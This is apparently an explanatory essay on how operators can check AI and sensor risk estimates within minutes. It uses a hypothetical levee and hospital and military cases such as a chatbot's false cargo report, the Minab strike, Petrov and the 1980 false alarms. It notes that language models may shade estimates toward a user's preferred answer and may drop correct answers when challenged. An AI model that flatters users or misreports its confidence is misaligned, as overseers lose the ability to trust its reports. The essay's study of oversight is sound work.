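The error came from the first use of AI, but the second, which put the finding into the standard format, hid how uncertain it was. The analyst could see on screen that the finding was a chatbot's interpretation of a manifest, while the formatted version looked like the documents that commanders are used to trusting. The new format added no evidence about the cargo and removed the most obvious reason to doubt the finding. Even if the chatbot had hedged its answer, an officer reading the finished report would have had to ask where the identification came from.

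Uncertainty can also get lost as a finding is passed along, even when everyone in the chain is careful. Suppose a finding requires that the manifest is genuine, the chatbot has read it correctly, and the intercepts refer to the same ship. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent. If each person passes on a conclusion and mentions only the doubt about their own step, the last reader sees 90 percent. With seven such steps, the true chance would be below half. At the levee, "49 percent, with three gauges out" may become "about even" by the time it reaches the mayor and "it'll probably hold" by the time it reaches the hospital.

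The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) states that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions, and neither did the Pacific special operations command, where the underlying information came from. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake. Outlets in several countries have repeated the story, but they all rely on the same four sources, so the repetition doesn't confirm it.

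If the account is accurate, human oversight worked, though very late. The case gives little indication of how often such reports get through. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case, but gave no numbers. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single set of guidelines for using AI. One office may therefore require analysts to disclose a chatbot's help while another does not.

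### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. Other reports say at least 123 children were killed.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The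 people who approved the target did not have this information, although it was held elsewhere in the American military.

They were also short of time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had only days to assess them. The staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps rank targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Even if 99.5 percent of the records in a target database were up to date, a list of 1,000 targets would still include about five with outdated records.

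Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. Satellite images show a school separated from the compound. People who disagree about AI's role agree that the intelligence was out of date. The available reporting does not show that an AI system independently chose to attack a school.

Whether reliance on AI helped cause the strike is disputed. Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

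In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the human analysts who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They thought more AI might have saved the school, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. An ordinary internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

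The accounts from Bloomberg's officials and Palantir can both be true. People failed to correct the record, and hurried staff may then have assumed that the software would catch the error. If both accounts are true, the staff were relying on the software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. An operator at the levee can make the same mistake by assuming that the system would have raised a warning if a gauge had failed.

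It is harder to say whether the school would have survived if the staff had not used Maven. The record had been wrong for years, so a slower team using the same database might have approved the same target, though it would have had more time to compare images. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, blames the command rather than the speed of the work. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

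Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many outdated records they miss. They also can't find a note like the one from 2019 unless someone connects them to the system that holds it.

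The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and has not published its findings. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that officials described the inquiry as nearly complete, while a Pentagon official said it was still going on. O'Connor wrote on 26 November, three weeks after the elections, that the findings were still unreleased. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns the legality of the attack and does not establish what part Maven played.

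### Two reviewers and one faulty gauge

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the Minab target. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all receive the same assumption.

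A calculation for the levee shows why. Suppose the system's estimate is badly wrong on 10 of 100 high-water nights. On 8 of those nights, the cause is a faulty gauge, which the system's summary doesn't show. On the other 2, the cause is a mistake visible in the summary, such as a river forecast for the wrong date. A reviewer who reads only the summary notices 80 percent of the visible mistakes and none of the gauge faults, while one who also checks the gauges notices 80 percent of both.

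| Who reviews the estimate | Wrong estimates that get through, per 100 nights |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| One person who reads the summary | 8.4 |
| Two people who read the summary | 8.1 |
| One person who checks the gauges | 2 |
| Two people who check the gauges separately | 0.4 |

Over 300 nights, a second person reading the summary prevents about one wrong estimate. Even ten readers would miss the 8 wrong estimates caused by faulty gauges. A second AI system would do no better if it worked from the same summary.

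The extra signature can even do harm by making the estimate look safer than it is. If reviewers never reject a correct estimate, a mayor who believed that two people had checked the gauges separately would expect about one approved estimate in 226 to be badly wrong. If both had read only the summary, the real rate would be about one in 12. Believing the lower rate, the mayor might see no need to ask anyone about the gauges.

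The calculation underestimates reviewers who read only the summary, because they may know something it leaves out. An operator who remembers the contractor's visit can catch the gauge fault without leaving their chair. At Minab, a reviewer who happened to know the town might have stopped the strike. Central Command's team for assessing risks to civilians existed partly to supply this kind of knowledge, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the site.

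Such knowledge can come from an unexpected person. When an American warship fired on its own side's jets, the rest of the strike group got its first sign of trouble from the group's military lawyer. The lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on something that others had identified as an enemy missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone who had heard only "enemy missile" would have lacked that evidence and had no reason to object.

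### Estimates just below the cut-off

The threshold for moving the hospital's patients is 50 percent, and the screen shows 49. The evidence may support that estimate, but people who know the threshold and would rather not reach it can usually find a way to keep the estimate below it.

An engineer can bring an estimate below the 50 percent cut-off without lying. There may be two reasonable values for the strength of the soil, one of which gives 52 percent and the other 49, and the engineer may pick the second because moving patients on ventilators is dangerous and expensive. Software can develop the same bias without anyone intending it. If a hospital complains about needless moves, and the developers keep whichever version of the model causes the fewest, they may be selecting for estimates just under 50. A language model given both the cut-off and the hospital's preferred answer may also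 favour an estimate below the cut-off, since such models tend to agree with their users. Estimates can also be pushed upwards if people fear being blamed for a missed breach more than they fear the consequences of a false alarm.

No one can detect any of this from a single estimate of 49 percent, but they can from a log of many estimates. Suppose a system has produced 40 estimates between 45 and 54 percent, over many separate floods. Nothing about rivers makes 50 percent special, so roughly 20 estimates should fall on each side of it. If 30 fall below and only 10 above, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction in about one of every 900 such logs.

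This test requires no breaches and only 40 estimates, fewer than half of the 96 needed for a rough check of calibration. The 40 estimates have to come from separate floods.

A drop in the number of estimates at 50 percent may have an innocent explanation. Low estimates are more common than high ones in most places, so their number should fall gradually as the percentage rises. Some systems also avoid or favour round numbers. An authority can check for these effects by looking at the same system's estimates around 40 and 60 percent, or at its estimates for levees with no hospital behind them. A sharp drop at 50 percent that appears only where a hospital is at stake is hard to explain innocently.

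The harm depends on how much someone has changed the estimate. If the true chance is 51 percent and the screen shows 49, leaving the patients in place adds only 0.08 expected deaths. If the true chance is 70 percent, it adds 1.6. The log provides some evidence of how large the changes were. If estimates of 50 to 54 percent are scarce but those of 55 to 70 are as common as expected, the changes were probably small. If the whole range from 50 to 70 is nearly empty, some were probably large.

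One precaution is to withhold the cut-off from the people who produce the estimate and let the operator compare the estimate with it. That won't work where everyone already knows the rule, but the authority can still save the model's raw output before anyone adjusts it.

An operator who has only the lopsided log can still use it to correct a displayed estimate. If 20 of the 40 estimates should have been above the cut-off and only 10 were, about 10 of the 30 below it should have been above. Suppose, then, that one in three estimates of 49 percent was lowered from a higher figure. If those higher figures averaged more than 52 percent, the average chance behind a displayed 49 percent is above 50 percent, and the operator should move the patients.

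## How can an operator check the figure within minutes?

The authority can search its log for suspicious patterns when there is no emergency, but during the flood the operator has ten minutes. The operator should do the quickest checks first and stop once no remaining check could change the decision.

### In the first few seconds

The operator should first read which event and time window the figure covers. Suppose the system issued the 49 percent at 9 p.m. for the next six hours, and it is now midnight with no breach. If the danger is steady from hour to hour, the chance for the remaining three hours is about 29 percent. If the river will peak at 2 a.m., most of the danger is still to come and the chance is still close to 49 percent. This check prevents a misunderstanding, but it can't show whether the estimate is any good.

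The operator next compares the estimate with the threshold for action. The estimate is 49 percent and the town's threshold is 2.5 percent. To bring the estimate down to that threshold, new evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely on a safe night as before a breach. The other checks are therefore for the hospital, whose threshold is 50 percent.

Third, the operator can check how old the inputs are and whether they are plausible. If the screen shows a time beside each reading, the operator can quickly see, for example, that a river gauge last reported three hours ago.

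An operator can spot some false readings because they are implausible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes a night when an American warning display showed 220 missiles that had already hit their targets, although nothing had exploded. But a plausibility check won't catch a small error, such as a river gauge reading 20 centimetres too low.

Finally, the operator should look for any flag that conditions are unfamiliar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, includes signs of a mismatch between training and use among the cues that overseers need. A flag that the river is higher than any level in the training data means the system's past record may not apply tonight, but it doesn't show whether 49 percent is too high or too low. The absence of a flag is weak reassurance, because a simple flag tests each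 input separately. It would miss the combination of a high river and frozen ground if the training data included each condition but never both together.

### Within a minute

An operator with a minute to spare can compare the estimate with the base rate. If one high-water night in a thousand ends in a breach, the evidence must have multiplied the odds about 960 times to reach 49 percent, and the operator can check whether any of it was that strong. If muddy seepage multiplies the odds by seven, it would take three or four separate signs of that strength. An estimate of 49 percent that rests on one slightly unusual pressure reading is probably too high. This check depends on choosing a suitable base rate, though, and the average for all high-water nights doesn't fit a levee facing its worst flood on record.

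An operator can quickly check how often levees were breached after similar estimates if someone has put the system's record on a card beforehand. There will be too few breaches to show much, but the card can also show how accurate the river forecasts behind the estimate have been. Suppose the river peaked above its forecast in 21 of the last 30 floods. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, 21 or more would be too low in only about one in 47 such records, so the forecasts probably tend to be too low. If tonight's forecast peak is close to the top of the levee, the true chance of overtopping is then higher than the screen shows. The operator can't use the record to detect a fault that began this evening.

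The change since the last estimate can help an operator find what to check. If the estimate jumped from 12 to 49 percent in one update while the river rose two centimetres, a single new reading is probably responsible. A system that uses its information well has already allowed for any rise it can predict, so even after estimates of 20, 35 and 49 percent, its next estimate should average 49, rather than the 63 or so an operator might expect from the trend. If the log shows that estimates usually keep climbing once they start, the system reacts too slowly, and the operator has a reason to assume a higher probability than its current estimate.

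The last check is to run the system again without its most influential sensor. Suppose that leaving out pressure gauge 14 lowers the estimate from 49 to 8 percent. The hospital decision then depends on one gauge. If the operator thinks there is a one in five chance that the gauge is broken, the chance of a breach is 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 8, or about 41 percent. The drop doesn't prove that the gauge is wrong, because a real weak spot may affect only the nearest gauge. Even if the estimate barely changes, all the gauges could share an error, such as a wrong height in the survey.

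Designers have to build this rerun into a monitoring system, but with a language model the operator can do it by pasting the readings into a new conversation with one left out. Asking again with the full set is also useful, because the model may give a different answer to the same readings.

### Sending a patrol

All the checks so far use information that the system or the authority already has. An independent check uses evidence that doesn't come from the sensors, data or model behind the estimate. At the levee, a patrol with torches could look for muddy water at the foot of the embankment. Suppose patrols find seepage before 70 percent of breaches and in 10 percent of cases when the levee holds.

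The likelihood ratio for finding seepage is 70 ÷ 10, or 7. For finding none it is 30 ÷ 90, or one third. The operator multiplies the odds by whichever ratio applies:

- The odds before the patrol reports are 0.49 ÷ 0.51, or 0.96.
- If the patrol finds seepage, the odds become 0.96 × 7 = 6.7, which is a probability of 87 percent.
- If it finds none, they become 0.96 ÷ 3 = 0.32, which is 24 percent.

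The operator would move the hospital's patients at 87 percent and keep them in place at 24. The patrol has a 39 percent chance of finding seepage (0.49 × 0.70 + 0.51 × 0.10). The expected number of deaths with the check is therefore

0.39 × 4 + 0.61 × 0.24 × 8 ≈ 2.75

The first part is the number of deaths expected from moving the patients after the patrol finds seepage, and the second is the number expected from keeping them in place after it finds none. Without the patrol, the best choice is to keep them in place, with 3.92 expected deaths. The patrol therefore reduces expected deaths by about 1.2, some 60 percent of the reduction possible with certainty.

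The same patrol would be useless if the estimate were below 12.5 percent, because even finding seepage would not raise the chance to the hospital's threshold. It would also be useless above 75 percent, because finding no seepage would not lower the chance to the threshold.

Waiting has a cost. If the delay adds d deaths to a later move, the check is worth making as long as

0.394 × (4 + d) + 1.18 < 3.92

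which means that d must be less than about 3. Ten minutes would rarely cost that much. If the danger is steady over the six hours, the chance of a breach in any ten minutes is about 2 percent, so even if an early breach killed all 8 of the patients whom a move could save, the delay would add about 0.15 expected deaths. The cost could reach 3 if the road is about to flood or the ambulances are about to leave for another job. The patrol is also in danger. For two people on the embankment, the same calculation gives at most 0.04 expected deaths.

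The benefit depends on how the patrol searches and on what the system already knows.

| Situation | Chance of a breach if seepage found | Chance if none found | Expected deaths saved | Deaths added by delay that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol as described | 87% | 24% | 1.17 | 3.0 |
| Patrol has time for only half the levee | 87% | 40% | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Seepage is common at tonight's water pressure | 63% | 32% | 0.56 | 1.0 |
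| The 49% already includes the patrol's report | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the patrol is half as likely to find seepage, whether or not a breach is coming. Finding seepage is therefore as strong a sign of a coming breach as before, but finding none is weaker evidence against one.

The seepage report in the third row partly overlaps with the system's own evidence, because high pressure inside the embankment causes seepage and the system's estimate already includes the pressure. Suppose that on nights with pressure like tonight's, patrols find seepage 40 percent of the time when the levee holds. The likelihood ratio then falls from 7 to 1.75. An operator who used 7 would count part of the pressure twice.

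In the last row, the system has already counted the patrol's report. At 49 percent, counting it again does little harm, because the two choices are close in expected deaths. But if the screen showed 30 percent with the seepage included, multiplying the odds by 7 again would give 75 percent. The operator would then choose the option with 4 expected deaths over the one with 2.4. The patrol should therefore report to the operator first, and the screen should list which reports the estimate includes.

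### What Stanislav Petrov checked

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov told TIME in 2015 that he thought the chances were 50-50 that the warnings were real, almost the same probability that the levee's operator faced. He correctly reported a false alarm.

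One of his reasons was a plausibility check. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he decided nobody starts a war with just five missiles. A likelihood ratio shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 1 to 25, which would lower a 50 percent chance of a real attack to about 4 percent. The argument would fail against an enemy who fired a few missiles first to destroy the Soviet command.

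Petrov also told the BBC that the alert seemed too clean, because it had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks. This is a weaker reason to doubt the alert, since a perfect result is suspicious only if real launches usually fail some of the checks.

His third reason was that a group of radar operators, an apparently independent source, told him they had seen no missiles. Forden and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union's ground-based radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes later than the satellites could detect a launch. If the operators were using those radars and reported in the first few minutes, their screens would have been empty whether or not missiles had been launched. A negative report from a sensor that couldn't yet have detected the event has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of a patrol's report that a levee is dry if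 the patrol arrives before the water has had time to seep through.

Forden and colleagues think the false alarm came from sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The sun, the satellite and an American missile base had lined up near the autumn equinox, an alignment the new system's designers had not allowed for. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. The five warnings were much weaker evidence than five separate observations, because one satellite had produced them all from the same glare.

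Later accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. The BBC says a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Some specialists reply that he could not launch anything and that at least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. They also say Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. According to Forden and colleagues, the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered staff there calling him for more information.

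His decision is also weak evidence of how well his method works in general. If the chances really were 50-50, a coin toss would have been right half the time.

### When two kinds of sensor must agree

American officers had a better independent check in June 1980 and were slow to act on it. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, had two sets of displays. One showed data directly from the satellites and coastal radars used to detect missiles launched from submarines. The other showed an analysis from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command.

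*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs what happened on 3 June. At 2:25 a.m. the display with NORAD's analysis showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. By 2:28 NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything.

The alarm nevertheless lasted until 2:57. Duty officers at the Pentagon called one conference at 2:39 and a more senior one at 2:49, and the second led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. A 47-cent chip had caused the alarm by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD to the other centres. The direct sensor data did not pass through that chip, so they were an independent check, but the officers' procedures did not cover what to do when the displays disagreed. At the levee,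 the rule could be written on a card in advance: "Move the patients if there is seepage; otherwise, keep them here and look again in an hour."

American missile warning has long relied on "dual phenomenology", the use of two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects. Satellites detect the infrared heat of a launch, and radars detect the missile itself. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the method works under a 2011 military instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. The method protects against errors like the one in 1983, because sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from an infrared sensor but not from a radar.

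Suppose each kind of sensor gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will give one on the same night once in a million nights. But if one in ten infrared false alarms has a cause that also affects the radar, such as a fault in shared software, both will be wrong on one night in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Two sensors of the same kind give less protection than two of different kinds. The year after the Petrov incident, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the American missile fields from a different angle. This guarded against reflections, but not against a fault common to both satellites. At the levee, a second pressure gauge of the same make could likewise share a fault with the first, so a person with a torch is a more independent check, as radar was for the satellites.

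Requiring both sensors to agree means missing more real attacks and waiting for the slower sensor. If each independently detects 90 percent of real attacks, both detect only 81 percent. Hayes reports that the instruction treats shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad differently. These arrive so quickly that commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. The troops use the warnings mainly to protect themselves, which usually does less harm than a mistaken counterattack.

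The same distinction applies to the two levee decisions. One credible sensor is enough to evacuate the town, but the operator should look for a second kind of evidence before deciding about the hospital, if there is time.

### Asking a language model whether it is sure

If the 49 percent comes from a language model, the easiest check, typing "Are you sure?", is unreliable because it gives the model no new evidence about the river and can make a correct answer worse. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned correct answers, while others mostly kept them.

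Repeating the challenge doesn't help. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked "Are you sure?" nine times in a row. The share of mathematics questions that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, got right fell from 31.6 percent to 26.8 percent at its lowest point. When they typed "You are wrong" instead, it fell from 31.5 to 19.1 percent. Newer models may change their answers less often, but consistency alone doesn't show that an answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on short factual questions, empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers.

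If a model lowers its estimate from 49 to 35 percent when asked "Are you sure?", the operator should trust the 49 less but shouldn't adopt the 35.

Asking for reasons is only slightly better. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62 to 49 percent, but the explanations stayed as coherent and the answers as consistent as before, so an operator reading them would have had little sign of a problem. At the levee, an irrelevant paragraph in the patrol log, perhaps about a flood on another river, could distort an estimate in the same way.

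An operator can usefully ask the model which three readings most influenced its estimate and when each one arrived. The model's answer may not accurately describe how it reached the figure, but the operator can check those readings directly.

### Asking a second model

A second language model may not catch the first one's error, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when different companies had made them, so an operator can't avoid the problem by choosing the two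 best models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is about

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions r was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two models are worth 1.4, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6.

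Agreement among the models was much weaker evidence than it would have been if they were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in 11, rather than about one time in 10,000. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but nobody could have told which one without already knowing the answer.

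Those tests all have fixed answers, while the operator needs a probability. For numerical estimates, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the average squared error of k equally good models as

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

where σ is the typical error of one model and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model is typically off by 20 percentage points and the correlation is 0.6. Averaging two models reduces the typical error to about 18 points, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it below 15.5. With independent errors, two models would already reach 14. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds the same kind of limit when small models make rough numerical estimates.

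The operator learns very little if a second model gives a similar figure, such as 48 percent. If it gives 10 percent from the same readings, at least one of the models is badly wrong, and the operator may be able to find out why by spending a minute checking which reading they treat differently. A hydraulic calculation is a better check than another language model because it uses physics instead of patterns in text, although any error in the gauges will affect it too.

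### Between accepting and rejecting

An operator who still doubts the 49 percent can do more than accept or override it. According to Gaube and colleagues, an air-traffic controller who receives an AI system's recommendation can also modify it or seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff. If the risk is high, the controller can switch off part of the system and return to manual procedures, and can call technical support. This list comes from working through an example, so it doesn't show how well controllers choose among the options.

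An operator can save lives by modifying a recommendation, even without further evidence. The levee system recommends keeping all the hospital's patients in place, but the operator could move some of them. Suppose half are fairly stable, and moving them would cause 1 death but prevent 4 if the levee breached. Moving the other, more fragile half would cause 3 deaths and prevent 4. The threshold for moving patients is then a 25 percent chance of a breach for the stable half and 75 percent for the fragile half. At 49 percent, the operator should move only the stable patients. This cuts expected deaths from 3.92 to 2.96, nearly as large a reduction as the patrol would bring. After that, the patrol would prevent only about 0.2 more expected deaths.

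If the hospital can't divide its patients, the operator can take a reversible step while the patrol is out, such as calling the ambulances and having staff prepare everyone for a move. This option isn't on Gaube and colleagues' list, but the Strategic Air Command used it in 1980 when it had crews start their engines without taking off. Suppose waiting for the patrol would add 3 deaths to a move, which cancels the patrol's benefit, and preparation cuts that to 1. Even if keeping the ambulances at the hospital causes 0.1 expected deaths elsewhere, preparing and waiting results in almost 0.7 fewer expected deaths than leaving the patients in place.

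Operators need a rule for ending a reversible step. When the same chip caused another false alarm on 6 June 1980, the conference of command centres ended within four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. Preparations can also escalate before anyone finds the error. In the case of the Chinese ship, aircraft were already in the air by then.

Switching off a function makes sense when a fault keeps producing false figures. The instruction Hayes analyses tells crews who send warnings of shorter-range missiles to disable the sending system, if necessary, until someone corrects the fault. At the levee, if the patrol finds gauge 14 hanging loose, the operator should remove that gauge from the calculation and keep the rest of the system running.

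If the whole system is unreliable, the operator needs a backup. Gaube and colleagues note that many air-traffic organisations keep a basic one with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. For the levee, this could be a patrol along the embankment every half hour and a painted depth marker read by torchlight. The operator should also tell the hospital that the automatic warnings are off, because its staff might otherwise take the silence to mean the levee is safe.

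## Who should decide when there is no time to check?

In some emergencies, nobody may check the machine's estimate in time, so people have to decide beforehand who or what acts if that happens. A pilot who has blacked out in a dive can't check anything. The levee's operator has ten minutes, which is enough to send out a patrol and look up a base rate, but may be on the phone to the mayor when the estimate appears.

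### Four ways to divide the decision

A flood authority could divide the decision between operator and machine in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | If the operator doesn't respond | Time the operator needs on the night | Example at the levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must approve | Nothing happens | Minutes, to notice, understand, decide and act | The system proposes moving the hospital's patients and waits |
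| The machine acts unless a human objects | The machine acts | The same minutes, all before the deadline | The system calls the ambulances after five minutes unless the operator cancels |
| The machine acts alone within set limits | The machine acts | None | The system closes a floodgate when the river passes a mark |
| A fixed rule ties each probability to an action | Nothing happens, unless a machine carries out the rule | Seconds, to read the figure and follow the rule | A card reads "2.5 percent: evacuate the town. 50 percent: move the patients too" |

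*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, has a similar scale. It runs from systems that only inform or advise, through "limited control", in which a machine may adjust one valve while an operator can veto it, to full autonomy. Adelard warns that human approval may not suit systems built for rapid decisions. It expects full autonomy to be limited, for now, to uses where the system can't do anything dangerous.

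Approval and a veto take the same work from the operator, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose that happens on one night in ten. If evacuating the town needs approval, the expected deaths at an estimate of 49 percent are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19.6, or about 2.9. If the system evacuates the town unless the operator objects, the expected deaths are 1. For the hospital at 49 percent, the default changes the expected deaths by less than 0.01. The default should be whichever action is better on the machine's estimate alone, so a single system may need a veto for one decision and approval for another.

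A fixed rule, like the Space Station's collision thresholds, saves the most time for a human who still has to act. But it prevents the operator from using knowledge that only they have, such as the contractor's visit to the gauge. The authority can reduce this problem by letting the operator change the probability but not the threshold. The card might add, "If a patrol finds seepage that the screen doesn't list, treat the figure as above 50 percent." The operator can then add evidence without reopening the argument about how many deaths justify a move.

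### When a veto is too short to be oversight

A veto gives a person control over a case only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act ≤ length of the veto window

Suppose the levee's operator takes 20 seconds to notice an order, three minutes to look at the inputs and ring the patrol, and 10 seconds to cancel. The total is three and a half minutes, which fits into a five-minute window but not a one-minute one. An operator with one minute can still cancel the order, but can't know whether that is right.

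Suppose 10 of the system's 100 orders are wrong. An operator with enough time might cancel 8 of the wrong orders and, by mistake, 4 of the 90 sound ones. This operator is 18 times as likely to cancel a wrong order as a sound one. An operator without enough time who cancels one order in ten on a hunch will, on average, stop 1 wrong order and 9 sound ones. Wrong and sound orders are then equally likely to be cancelled, so the hunch has a likelihood ratio of 1, as did the radar report that reached Petrov too early to be informative. An experienced operator's hunches may do better, but the authority would need evidence of that before relying on them.

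A window that is long enough for one case can be too short for several. If a storm produces twelve orders at once, each with a five-minute window, the operator can examine only one before time runs out. The other eleven take effect without any human having understood them.

Nobody actually oversees those eleven cases, even if someone is formally responsible for them. People did make a decision about them earlier, when they chose the thresholds, the length of the window and the orders that the system may give. If the operator can't examine a case, those choices are the only human decision about it, so they deserve close scrutiny.

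### Ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence for letting a machine act alone comes from fighter aircraft. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers fitted the F-16 with six warning systems over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who found the warnings premature ignored them or switched them off.

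The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a hard pull-up will soon be too late to prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands control back to the pilot.

The designers' main problem was deciding when the system should act. They asked test pilots to dive at the ground from many angles and pull up when they were close enough. The pilots didn't want to get nearer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the designers had the system wait until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. The researchers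 call the margin between the pilots' limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget".

The late timing also makes the system less likely to intervene wrongly. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is would already have pulled up, so the lack of a response by then is strong evidence that the pilot needs help. Arrows that converge on the pilot's display give some warning, and the pilot can pull harder than the system or disable it. But nobody can weigh up a case in half a second. The designers made the human decision years earlier, when they ranked their aims: do no harm, don't interfere with the mission, and only then prevent collisions.

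In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio as the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the automatic recovery system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Shapiro also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. On its own, that record rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 560, and staged dives may be easier to recover from than real ones.

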